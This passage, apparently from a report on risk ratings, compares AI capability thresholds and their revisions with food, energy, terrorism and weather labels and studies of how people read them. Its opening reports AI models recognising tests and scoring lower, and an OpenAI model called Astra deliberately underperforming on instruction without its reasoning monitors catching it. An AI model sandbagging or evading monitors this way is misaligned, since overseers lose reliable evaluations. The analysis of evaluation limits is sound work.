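The arithmetic of the working line treats errors as equally likely in either direction, but tests of AI models increasingly err towards scores that are too low, because models have become better at telling a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it can score below what it could do elsewhere. Anthropic's own analysis, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, found that Opus 4.6 can often tell the two apart even when it doesn't say so in its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hold back on it, but this recognition removes one reason to take the score at face value.

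According to the OpenAI safety overview, when testers instructed Astra to perform worse than it could, it did so without being caught by the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI did not report Astra holding back on its own initiative. Even so, raters now have less reason to trust the monitors to reveal a deliberately poor performance.

Repeating the test doesn't correct an error of this kind, and it can make the rating worse. Suppose a model's true ability is 66, just over the line of 65, but it reliably scores 4 points lower when it recognises a test. One run gives 62, and a rater with a standard error of 4 estimates a 23% chance that the model is over the line, which is enough for red under the nine-to-one rule. Ten independent runs also average 62, but with a standard error of only 1.3. The rater now puts the chance at just under 1% and gives the model a confident green.

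OpenAI says its evaluations give a lower bound on what Astra can do, since stronger elicitation could reveal more. A rater who accepts this should lower the working threshold further, but nobody has a good estimate of how far. Evidence from ordinary use avoids part of this problem, and METR relied on it in judging Opus 4.6, but it becomes available only after the company has chosen a label and released the model.

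## Ratings and scales that go out of date

A label that was right when testers gave it can be stale a few months later. The thing rated may have changed, its surroundings may have changed, or the scale may no longer separate the cases people need to tell apart. Testing the product again reveals only the first kind of change. A cereal needs a new measurement if its maker adds sugar to an amber-rated recipe, but a country that has had the same terrorism alert level for years may need a new scale.

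Some ratings were wrong from the start rather than out of date. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, describes how Anthropic worsened its rating for known biological and chemical weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

### Models that improve after release

People can get more out of a model without changing its weights. They can connect it to a web browser or a program that runs code, so that it can carry out steps it could previously only describe. Better prompts and repeated attempts also help. Further training on a narrow task does change the weights, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and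 that it had built automated tests to keep up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the revision no longer required safety tests of models that had been trained further, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

When better tools or training methods appear, a company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, so the model's rating has to allow in advance for tools and training methods that don't exist yet.

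Suppose a model scores 60% of a capability threshold and its measured ability doubles every four months. To reach the threshold, its score has to grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67, which takes log2 1.67 = 0.74 doublings, or about 2.9 months. A developer that retests every six months finds out about three months late.

| Time between tests | Highest score that stays under the threshold until the next test | How long the 60% model is over the threshold before a test shows it |
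|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 84% | About 2 days |
| 3 months | 59% | About 2 days |
| 6 months | 35% | 3 months |
| 12 months | 13% | 9 months |

A developer that retests every six months should treat any score above 35% as crossing the threshold, or accept that it will sometimes recognise a crossing late.

The four-month figure is close to one that METR has measured. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tracks the length of tasks that models complete about half the time, judged by how long the tasks take skilled people. Since 2023 that length has doubled every 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months. This is the pace of successive new models, and a single released model that gains only from better tools and prompts probably improves more slowly. Slower growth makes crossings rarer but no easier to notice. If the ability doubled once a year, the model would cross after 8.8 months and a six-monthly test would show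 it at month 12, again about three months late.

In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains that testing every three months had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The new rule called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts both better algorithms and more computation, or after six months' worth of improvements made since training. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after the old deadline, and that some of them had left out basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several attempts.

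Whether the longer interval was a good choice depends on how much of the model's ability the rushed tests missed. In the example, a quarterly test that drew out only 90% of what the model could do would miss the crossing at month 3 and detect it at month 6, when a thorough six-monthly test would also detect it. But a model that started at 80% of the threshold would be well over it by month 3, and a quarterly test that drew out at least three-quarters of the model's ability would detect the crossing then.

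The six-month rule no longer applies. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current in early December, sets no fixed interval for retesting. Anthropic instead promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A reader's information can therefore be seven months old when the next report appears. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly more risk than any it has analysed. If better tools improve a released model, the change would normally not be covered until the next regular report.

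This delay happens in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the documents Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. In October 2026 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

### Changes around the model

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI depends partly on how people use the model. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. A company can push an unchanged model over this threshold by giving it more access.

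Other changes make a label too strict. For example, once defenders fix the software flaws that a model can find, the model's red rating becomes a false red.

The baseline can change too. Many thresholds concern how much a model helps an attacker compared with what the attacker already had. Suppose each new model makes a successful attack 10% more likely than the last one did. No model looks dangerous compared with its predecessor, yet after ten of them the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. To guard against this, Anthropic suggests a fixed baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023 for its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons.

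OpenAI allows itself to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This is reasonable for a single release, because safeguards on one model prevent less harm when people can get the same help from another. But if every developer adopted the same rule, the least careful company would strongly influence everyone's standards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, made a similar complaint when he predicted a race to the bottom.

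### Scales that stop separating cases

The US terrorism alert scale had five colours, but officials never used the lowest two, green and blue. From 2002 to 2011 they changed the level 17 times and raised it to red only once, according to Zuckerman's *National Terrorism Threat Level* (2012), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In practice the scale had two levels, yellow and orange, and she argues that the difference between them meant little to the public.

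The threat may really have been high for nine years. Defense Media Network's *A New Code* notes that officials never published criteria for the levels, so nobody outside the government could check. But the incentives suggest another explanation. An official who lowered the level to green shortly before an attack would have been in serious trouble, while leaving it at yellow for another year carried little risk.

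The government announced the end of the colours in January 2011 and set a deadline of 27 April for the changeover, though Zuckerman dates it to May. The new system has two alerts, elevated and imminent. Each gives a summary of the threat, the places affected, advice on what to do, and an end date, so it expires without an official having to risk cancelling it. More than a year later the government had not issued one, even after US forces killed Osama bin Laden. Having no alert had become normal, as green never had under the old scale.

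The EU's energy label for household appliances ran from A to G when it appeared in the 1990s. Products improved, and by 2010 so many were near the top that the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above A instead of moving the cut-offs. From 2012, efficiency rules kept most new fridges below A+ off the market, so shoppers were choosing between three grades that all sounded excellent.

In March 2021 the EU went back to an A to G energy scale for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, with much stricter cut-offs. An A+++ fridge could become a C without using more electricity. The EU set the cut-off for A so high that hardly any product reached it at first, to leave room for improvement. The European Commission must review the scale again when it estimates that 30% of the units sold are rated A, or that 50% are rated A or B.

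The World Health Organization's pandemic phases failed to distinguish mild pandemics from deadly ones. Phase 6, the highest, applied to swine flu in 2009, which was mild for most people, and would have applied equally to a virus that killed millions. Declaring a pandemic also triggered vaccine contracts that some governments had signed. Critics accused the organisation of loosening its definition of a pandemic, since it had recently removed a phrase about enormous numbers of deaths from a description on its website. The organisation replied that severity had never been part of the formal definition. An independent review in 2011 found no wrongdoing but criticised the lack of a usable measure of severity. In 2013 the organisation replaced the six phases with four and told countries to base their measures on their own risk assessments.

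AI models reach the top of their tests much faster than fridges reach the top of a rating scale. Even *Time Horizon 1.1*, a new version of METR's test suite, had few tasks that the latest models failed. Changing the tasks also raised the measured pace of progress, cutting the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. By November 2026 METR's researchers were reporting that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

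A fixed threshold for training compute has the same weakness. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of models above the EU's threshold will rise from about 30 in April 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For a threshold ten times higher, it forecasts an increase from 2 models to 81, with a range of 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 models above the higher threshold at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528, so the number of models will probably grow, but it is unclear how many staff a regulator will need. The forecasts also depend on how models are counted. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and a regulator that counted each version separately would have a longer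 list.

Regulators could set the line at a tenth of the size of the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that about 14 to 16 new models a year would be above it, so regulators' workload would stay steady. But models would drop below the line without becoming any safer. If the largest run grows about 4.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate for AI models generally, a record-setting model would fall below the line after about 18 months, when many people may still be using it.

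### Recalibration or moving the line

Since scales do go out of date, a new cut-off is no proof of bad faith. Moving the line means changing a cut-off, or the rules attached to it, to avoid the consequence of crossing it. Four questions help to tell this from honest recalibration:

- Was something about to cross the line when the change came?
- Did the change tighten the rule anywhere, or only loosen it?
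- Does whatever the old label required still happen?
- Can outsiders rate old cases on the new scale and see what moved?

The answer to the question about timing is weak evidence alone, because people often notice vague wording only when something comes near it.

The EU's energy label does well on all four. The EU passed the law in 2017, years before the label changed, and nearly every appliance got a worse grade. Shops still had to display the label, and makers supplied both the old and new versions during the changeover. The US terrorism colours do badly on comparison, because a scale without criteria can't be matched to a new one, but dropping them didn't free the government from any obligation.

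Anthropic lengthened its retest interval just after missing a deadline, which looks bad, but on balance the change looks like recalibration. The same revision tightened a rule by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, where previously it only had to run tests specified in advance. Outsiders also know about the missed deadline because the company reported it.

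OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework dropped the Low and Medium risk levels but kept the two that trigger specific commitments, so the change let no model escape a safeguard. Mowshowitz regretted losing the information that the dropped levels gave. OpenAI also stopped rating models' risk after safeguards, which matters more because outsiders no longer get a label that they can check release decisions against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

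OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It now tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It deals with persuasion through usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which criterion persuasion failed. Goldman and Kahn collected responses to the change. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving less priority to risks as AI systems were "inching up" on them. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked to remain anonymous, defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to pin down than a weapons attack.

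The defence is partly convincing, but Shanghai AI Lab did measure persuasion a few months later, and it rated most models yellow. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in 2024, higher than in any other category. Medium was low enough for release, so OpenAI was not avoiding an immediate consequence. But it removed a threshold that a later model might have crossed, and put nothing in its place that applies before release. Of these changes, this one comes closest to moving a threshold to avoid crossing it.

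In May 2026, version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy reworded the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". A model now reaches it if it can substitute for the scarce expertise of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A 2025 threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. A model that doubled the speed of such a programme's ordinary technicians but couldn't replace its leading scientist might have met the 2025 threshold but would not meet the new one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts expert substitution as the main scenario but worries about considering only that route. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but the rewording narrowed the threshold, and outsiders can't easily see which models it affected.

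Anthropic changed its AI research threshold twice. The February version referred to AI compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic confirmed in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of progress.

The two readings, doubled overall progress and doubled researcher productivity, are far apart. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the speed of algorithmic progress rises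 with the square root of researchers' labour, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tripling that speed would then take nine times the labour, while doubled productivity would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth.

Anthropic therefore chose the reading much harder to meet, though the original sentence supports it and the clarification came only five weeks later. Anthropic told readers that the substance had not changed significantly, but conceded in the changelog that it had made "some substantive changes".

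Version 3.4, on 8 July, ruled out another case, in which progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic argued that such a trend might just continue, whereas the threshold was for the start of a runaway acceleration. The company's August risk report describes its models as of 15 July, a week after the change. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports METR's calculation that the unpublished figures implied progress 1.97 times as fast as before, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards "not crossed". The gap between 1.97 and 2 means little because METR's own estimate of the speed-up ranged from about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating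 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The July change did not affect that judgement, because progress at Anthropic had sped up instead of holding steady. On 10 November the company stated in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A company trying to stay under a threshold would be unlikely to declare that it had met it on the basis of a forecast. Outsiders can't check the forecast, though, because Anthropic had METR redact the relevant figures.

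Crossing a threshold also had milder consequences for Anthropic by then, because it could no longer force the company to pause. Crossing this one now brings security research, detailed logging of AI development, alignment assessments, and outside review of any heavily redacted risk report. The stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. It believes that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development. February's rewrite reduced the consequences of crossing the threshold much more than the later rewordings moved the threshold itself.

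Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to treat a dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far, but he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to trigger it, even if keeping the rule has real drawbacks. He doesn't want thresholds fixed for ever, because a company that could never relax its rules would avoid making them strict.

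## How people respond to coloured labels

A developer's safety rules bind the developer, but a rating affects everyone else only if they see it, understand it and act on it. Researchers have studied these steps most thoroughly with food labels, because shoppers make millions of choices and tills record them.

### Noticing and understanding

In 2016, while choosing a label for the front of food packets, the French government asked researchers to test four candidates in supermarkets. Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) describe the trial in *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*. Nutri-Couleurs was a French version of the British traffic light, with a separate colour for each nutrient. Nutri-Score gives the whole product a letter from A to E, on a strip that runs from green to dark orange. SENS uses four coloured pyramids to show how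 often to eat the food. Nutri-Repère prints amounts and percentages of daily intake with plain blue bars.

Interviewers spoke to shoppers in 20 of the stores, 1,844 before the labels appeared and 1,737 while they were in place. They asked the second group whether they had seen nutrition labels on the front of packets. They also showed shoppers three foods of the same kind and asked them to rank the foods by nutritional quality, using the table on the back of the packet or, where there were labels, the label on the front.

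| Label in the store | Noticed the labels | Correct ranking before | Correct ranking with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | | 55% | 52% |
| Nutri-Score | 48% | 56% | 89% |
| SENS | 46% | 65% | 79% |
| Nutri-Couleurs (traffic lights) | 31% | 61% | 28% |
| Nutri-Repère | 37% | 61% | 21% |

Three foods can be ordered in six ways, so a shopper who guesses has a 17% chance of getting the order right. Shoppers with traffic lights did only somewhat better, and much worse than shoppers reading the small print on the back. This is probably because shoppers have to combine a traffic-light label's several colours themselves, and the packet has no rule for doing so. Nutri-Score combines the information in advance. It also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers took the correct order from the nutrient score on which Nutri-Score is based, so shoppers only had to put the letters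 in alphabetical order.

Risk matrices, which are grids of likelihood against severity, take more effort to read. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) tested how well 2,699 members of the British public understood them in two randomised experiments. Each step up in likelihood meant a risk about five times as likely, as in the National Risk Register, the UK government's public list of threats to the country. In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw imaginary flood risks on one of three grids or in a short paragraph of text, then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks. People with the standard grid got 7.6 right on average and people with the text got 7.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Only a grid whose cells grew larger towards the dangerous corner did reliably better than the text, and its average was only 7.75.

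In the second experiment, with 1,273 people, the numbers on the axes mattered far more than the picture. Some people saw levels numbered 1 to 5, and others saw the same levels numbered 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. On the 1-to-5 scale, moving a risk from level 5 to level 4 looks like the same improvement as moving one from level 2 to level 1, but on the other scale the first move is a drop from 625 to 125 and the second is a drop from 5 to 1. People who saw the 1-to-625 scale averaged 10.4 right answers, compared with 7.6 for the others, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

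Using a grid instead of text raised scores by less than a point. One text version with the larger numbers and a separate key scored 10.9, while the ordinary grid with the same numbers and key scored 10.3. The same text with the key worked into its sentences scored only 9.2, probably because the sentences became long and dense. Even with the best of the twelve combinations, people got nearly four in ten questions wrong.

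### From the laboratory to the supermarket

Most studies of whether labels change choices take place in laboratories or online, including 95% of those reviewed in *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* (Song, Brown and colleagues, 2021). The paper pooled 134 studies and found that traffic lights multiplied the odds of choosing a healthier product by 1.5, which would raise the share of shoppers choosing it from 50% to 60%. Warnings about particular nutrients, like those in Chile, multiplied the odds by 3.61, which would raise the share to 78%.

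These figures don't fit together well. Nutrient warnings had the largest effect compared with no label, but when the researchers compared the label types with one another, Nutri-Score did better than warnings at steering people towards healthier products. They list this kind of inconsistency among the review's limitations. The safer reading is that colours and warnings both change choices in a laboratory, and that warnings are better at putting people off the worst products.

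Crosetto, Lacroix and colleagues (2019) tested the French candidate labels in a laboratory for *Nutritional and economic impact of five alternative front-of-pack nutritional labels*. They asked 691 people to shop for two days' food from a catalogue of 290 products and then, without warning, to do it again with labels on almost everything. People had to buy some of what they had picked, so careless choices cost money. A comparison group shopped twice without labels, and the quality of its baskets hardly changed.

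The researchers scored each basket with a formula from Britain's Food Standards Agency, which runs from −15 for the healthiest food to +40 for the least healthy. The average basket initially scored a little over 5. Dubois and colleagues used the same formula in their supermarket trial. They put 1.9 million stickers on 1,266 products in 40 supermarkets, testing each label in ten of them, and used 20 other supermarkets as controls. They analysed only weeks five to ten, when some of the novelty had worn off, and compared loyalty-card purchases with those from the same weeks a year earlier.

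| Label | Change in basket score, laboratory | Change in basket score, supermarkets |
|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | −2.65 | −0.142 |
| Nutri-Couleurs (traffic lights) | −1.40 | −0.115 |
| Nutri-Repère | −1.02 | −0.024 |
| SENS | −0.81 | −0.062 |

The supermarket effects were on average 17 times smaller, and none of the four was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Nutri-Score came closest, with an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. Shoppers in Nutri-Score stores bought 14% more foods from the healthiest third of each category, but they had bought few of those to begin with, so the increase came to about one extra purchase for every 48 shoppers in each category. They bought no fewer of the least healthy foods. A report could accurately describe the result as a 14% gain or as a 2.5% improvement in the basket.

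Low awareness explains only part of the gap between the supermarket and laboratory results. Just under half of the shoppers interviewed had noticed Nutri-Score. If the whole effect came from them, their baskets improved by about 0.3 points, still only a ninth of the laboratory figure. Unlabelled products don't explain the gap either. They made up more than a third of purchases because manufacturers took part voluntarily, but the basket score counted only labelled products. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in how people were choosing. The laboratory shoppers knew that researchers were watching, and they had seen the same catalogue without labels minutes earlier, which made the labels the obvious thing to react to, whereas the supermarket shoppers were shopping with habits, lists and children.

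The laboratory study did predict which label would do best. Nutri-Score came first and the traffic lights second in both studies, and the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.82, though with only four labels. It is therefore reasonable to use laboratory studies to choose between designs, but they give poor estimates of how well the chosen design will work. Dubois and colleagues cite a projection, based on the laboratory figures, that Nutri-Score could prevent about 7,680 deaths a year in France. If the benefit shrank in proportion to the supermarket result, the figure would be closer to 400.

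Labels also had more effect where products differed more in nutritional quality. Nutri-Score improved the nutritional quality of purchases of fresh prepared foods such as pizzas and quiches, which vary widely, by 0.275 points. It had no effect on bread purchases, because most of the loaves had similar scores. When a label puts nearly every product in the same band, people can't use it to choose between them, however well they understand it.

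Other studies of real purchases also found little or mixed benefit. A trial that sent traffic lights and other labels to 1,357 shoppers through a phone app found no significant effect over four weeks. *An Evaluation of the Nutri-Score System* found only three randomised trials of Nutri-Score on actual purchases. In one of them, at a university cafeteria with 484 customers, people who received the information were 10% more likely to buy a healthier item, but they bought just as many unhealthy ones and took in more calories. In the shopping experiment reported in *Labels Affect Food Choices, but in What Ways?*, people given labels bought about seven more products than those without, mostly healthy ones. Their average product was healthier, but their baskets held 1,732 more kilocalories. In *Are Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labels Influencing Food Choices and Purchases*, Braesco and Drewnowski (2023)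 reviewed 65 studies and concluded that the gains were small and depended on the setting, and that no format was clearly better than the others.

Warnings can still change real behaviour a lot, as they did in Chile, where they were compulsory and some surprised shoppers. The French shoppers probably already knew that croissants are not healthy.

A coarse label can discourage people from checking the details, even when they are still available. In a laboratory experiment, Crosetto's team recorded how often people opened the full nutrition table on two shopping trips. Among people who shopped without labels both times, views fell by 32% on the second trip, since they had already seen some of the tables. Views fell by 91% with traffic lights, which print the main figures and so reduce the need to open the table. They also fell by 70% with Nutri-Score, which gives a letter but no figures.

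### Green, red and the boundary between them

People infer more from a colour than the rule behind it supports. According to *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards*, people generally treat a hazard in a green cell as tolerable or acceptable, although the preferred practice is to use the colour only as a guide to the decision. In *Does Green Mean Healthy?* (2013), the psychologist Jonathon Schuldt showed students a candy bar with its calories printed on either a green or a red label. The students who saw green judged the bar healthier, even though the calorie count was the same. In Shanghai AI Lab's scheme, the developer of a green model still has to monitor it, and a reader who takes green to mean "safe" misses that requirement.

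Colour boundaries also distort choices about which risk to reduce. Sutherland and Protopopescu report in *Which risk should I fix?* that people were biased towards moving a risk from one colour of cell to another. Suppose red starts at 80 on some scale and yellow at 50, and a manager can make only one of two repairs. The first takes a risk from 82 to 78, and the second takes a risk from 78 to 55. Someone who follows the colours chooses the first, because it turns a red risk yellow, and gives up a reduction nearly six times as large.

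The bias was strongest among highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use risk matrices at work. Perhaps they look more closely at the whole diagram, including the misleading colours. The full study, published in 2023, asked people to choose between repairs and to say how much they would pay for them. Its researchers called the evidence preliminary and recommended leaving colour out of a risk matrix meant to inform people without bias.

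In 1963 the psychologists Henri Tajfel and Alan Wilkes asked people to estimate the lengths of eight lines, each a little longer than the last. When the researchers marked the four shorter lines A and the four longer ones B, people exaggerated the gap between the longest A and the shortest B. The tendency to see lines with the same letter as more alike than they are was weaker. Crosetto's shoppers did something similar with Nutri-Score. They treated its light green and dark green almost alike, and its orange and red almost alike, and so used a five-level scale as if it had three levels.

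Whether people drift towards the middle depends on whether they are giving the rating or reading it. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a cheap camera and a mid-priced one, and half chose each. When they added an expensive third camera, 57% chose the mid-priced one. A committee choosing between green, yellow and red faces a similar choice, and yellow is the easiest to defend afterwards. US officials kept the terrorism level at yellow or orange almost the whole time, though fear of blame explains this just as well as a preference for the middle.

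People who read labels seem to respond least to the middle of a scale, which raters tend to overuse. Crosetto's shoppers reacted mostly to the best and worst SENS ratings, and the two middle levels had little effect on what they bought. If both tendencies hold for AI ratings, raters will overuse yellow and readers will give it little attention, which would be a problem for a scheme that uses yellow as the early warning. This is a guess based on two related results, as no study seems to have tested it on a three-colour risk scale.

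The colour itself probably matters much less than what people think it stands for. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of experiments on colour, examined 50 results from studies that showed people red before a test of ability, and found 28 null and 7 mixed. In *Red Color and Risk-Taking Behavior in Online Environments*, 142 people inflated virtual balloons, earning more the further they went, and burst slightly fewer red balloons than blue ones (5.7 against 6.1, or 0.16 standard deviations). The difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Replacing red with purple would therefore change little if purple still marked the top band.

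### Alerts that last or keep coming back

People use a food label to make one decision, but an alert lasts for months or returns every winter. The usual worry is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have lived through false alarms ignore the next warning.

Research on the US terrorism colours mostly concerns the days around a change of level. The economists Jonathan Klick and Alexander Tabarrok (2005) found that crime in Washington fell by about 7% on days when the national level was orange. They attributed this to extra police on the streets, and adjusting for Metro ridership changed the estimate only slightly. The sociologist Robb Willer (2004) found that a government terror warning added an average of 2.75 points to President George W. Bush's approval rating the following week. That gives citizens a reason to doubt whoever sets the level, even if no official ever timed a warning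 to raise approval.

Neither study shows how the long months when the alert stayed at yellow affected ordinary people. Good evidence on this is scarce, partly because the alert covered the whole country, leaving no area for comparison.

The pandemic provided a better test of long exposure. From November 2020 the Italian government classed each region as yellow, orange or red, with restrictions tightening in that order. Federico Delussu, Michele Tizzoni and Laetitia Gauvin (2022) used data on people's movements to track compliance, and found that it declined in every tier, about twice as fast in the strictest as in the mildest. People were reacting to the daily burden of staying at home under a red label, not to a false alarm, since the virus was spreading and the colours followed its course. Because the colours had legal force, the study can't separate the effect of the label from that of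 the fines.

Tornado warnings in the United States are the best place to look for a cry-wolf effect, because about three-quarters of them are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared actual tornado casualties, rather than what people say they would do, in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected.

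JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and matched the answers with official records. People's beliefs about how often warnings were false did not correlate with the true rate in their county, and the true rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Because the survey relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, it could easily have missed a real effect. In 1996 South Carolina ordered coastal evacuations for two hurricanes that both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that few residents gave the first false alarm as a reason for staying the second time.

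An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) suggests why the results differ. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost improved both their compliance with the advice and their decisions.

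False alarms probably do some harm, but less than officials tend to assume, so a warning service gains more by giving the odds of an event than by holding back a few doubtful alerts. The colour of a British weather warning doesn't give those odds. The Met Office sets yellow, amber or red from the likelihood and impact of an event together, so a yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is nearly certain or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. A driver can't judge the second kind of yellow warning from experience of the first.

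Officials can also fail to act on a correct warning. On 29 October 2024 Spain's weather agency issued a red warning for the Valencia region at about half past seven in the morning. The regional government did not send an emergency alert to phones until after eight in the evening, when floodwater had already trapped many people. The floods killed more than 200 people.

### Labels on AI systems

Few studies have tested risk labels on AI, and most of those concern people who use a chatbot or a car. The largest is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). A sycophantic AI flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and the other three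 saw a banner above the chat throughout. The second group read only that the chatbot was an AI. The third read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the fourth also read that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings made people trust it slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made them a little less likely to say they would return. But the warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they were, or whether they intended to apologise or make amends.

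The researchers conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection, but their evidence for no effect is weaker than their title suggests. They had decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would not matter, yet their results for the explicit warnings are compatible with reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 in people's belief that they were right. The warnings could therefore still have a small benefit, but not a large one.

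A favourable label had a similarly mixed effect in Dorsch and Deroy's (2024) *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*. In the study, 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged three situations involving cars. Calling the AI "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements, but it made them think the technology would be easier to use and more benevolent.

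Certificates have a mixed record of raising trust. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment services, cites research that found AI certification labels had no effect on trust, and other research that found security seals raised trust in online shops. One proposed explanation is that a label raises trust in a system people find doubtful, but adds nothing once they find the system trustworthy enough. In a survey the study cites, about 71% of investors who had used automated investment services called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. The French supermarket example gives reason to doubt that such answers predict what investors would do. Errors can also weaken trust in labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-made images, found that users' trust was fragile when labels turned out to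 be wrong.

No published experiment seems to have shown buyers, investors or officials a model rated High or Critical, or green, yellow or red, and measured what they did next. Findings from other fields probably apply to these readers to varying degrees.

Supermarket shoppers' failure to notice labels and their weak habits of using them should carry over least to risk ratings. A company's head of security or a government official has a professional reason to look for a rating and often a written procedure that depends on it. Washington's police received different orders under an orange alert, so they did not need to find the colour persuasive. If a government tied procurement rules to a developer's Critical label, the label could change behaviour far more than any food label has, even if nobody's opinion of the model changed.

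The distortion at a boundary is more likely to persist, since it was strongest among numerate people, and analysts who read capability ratings are as numerate as any. An official might demand far more of a model just inside Critical than of one just below it. Expertise may protect people in other ways. Sutherland and colleagues found that the format of a grid made no difference to participants who had used risk matrices before, though there were too few of them to be sure. Someone who already knows that two levels are far apart is also like the people who saw 125 and 625 on the axis. Other readers can't learn that distance from the words High and Critical, or from the numbers 4 and 5.

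People in a hurry, at least, probably skip the details here too. Specialists at a safety institute will read all of a long system card like Astra's, but a procurement officer comparing six models, or a journalist with an hour to write, is more like the shopper who saw a letter and stopped opening the table.

The cry-wolf evidence is the hardest to apply to ratings of models. People can learn from tornado warnings because each one proves right or wrong within the hour. A rating of Critical means that a model could do great harm without safeguards, so a year without a disaster may mean that the rating was too strict or that the safeguards worked, and outsiders can't tell which. Readers could come to treat all such labels as false alarms even if every one was correct. Precautionary ratings add to the difficulty because "we cannot rule it out" gives no odds, and odds helped the people salting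 the roads.

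## Arguments for having only a few levels

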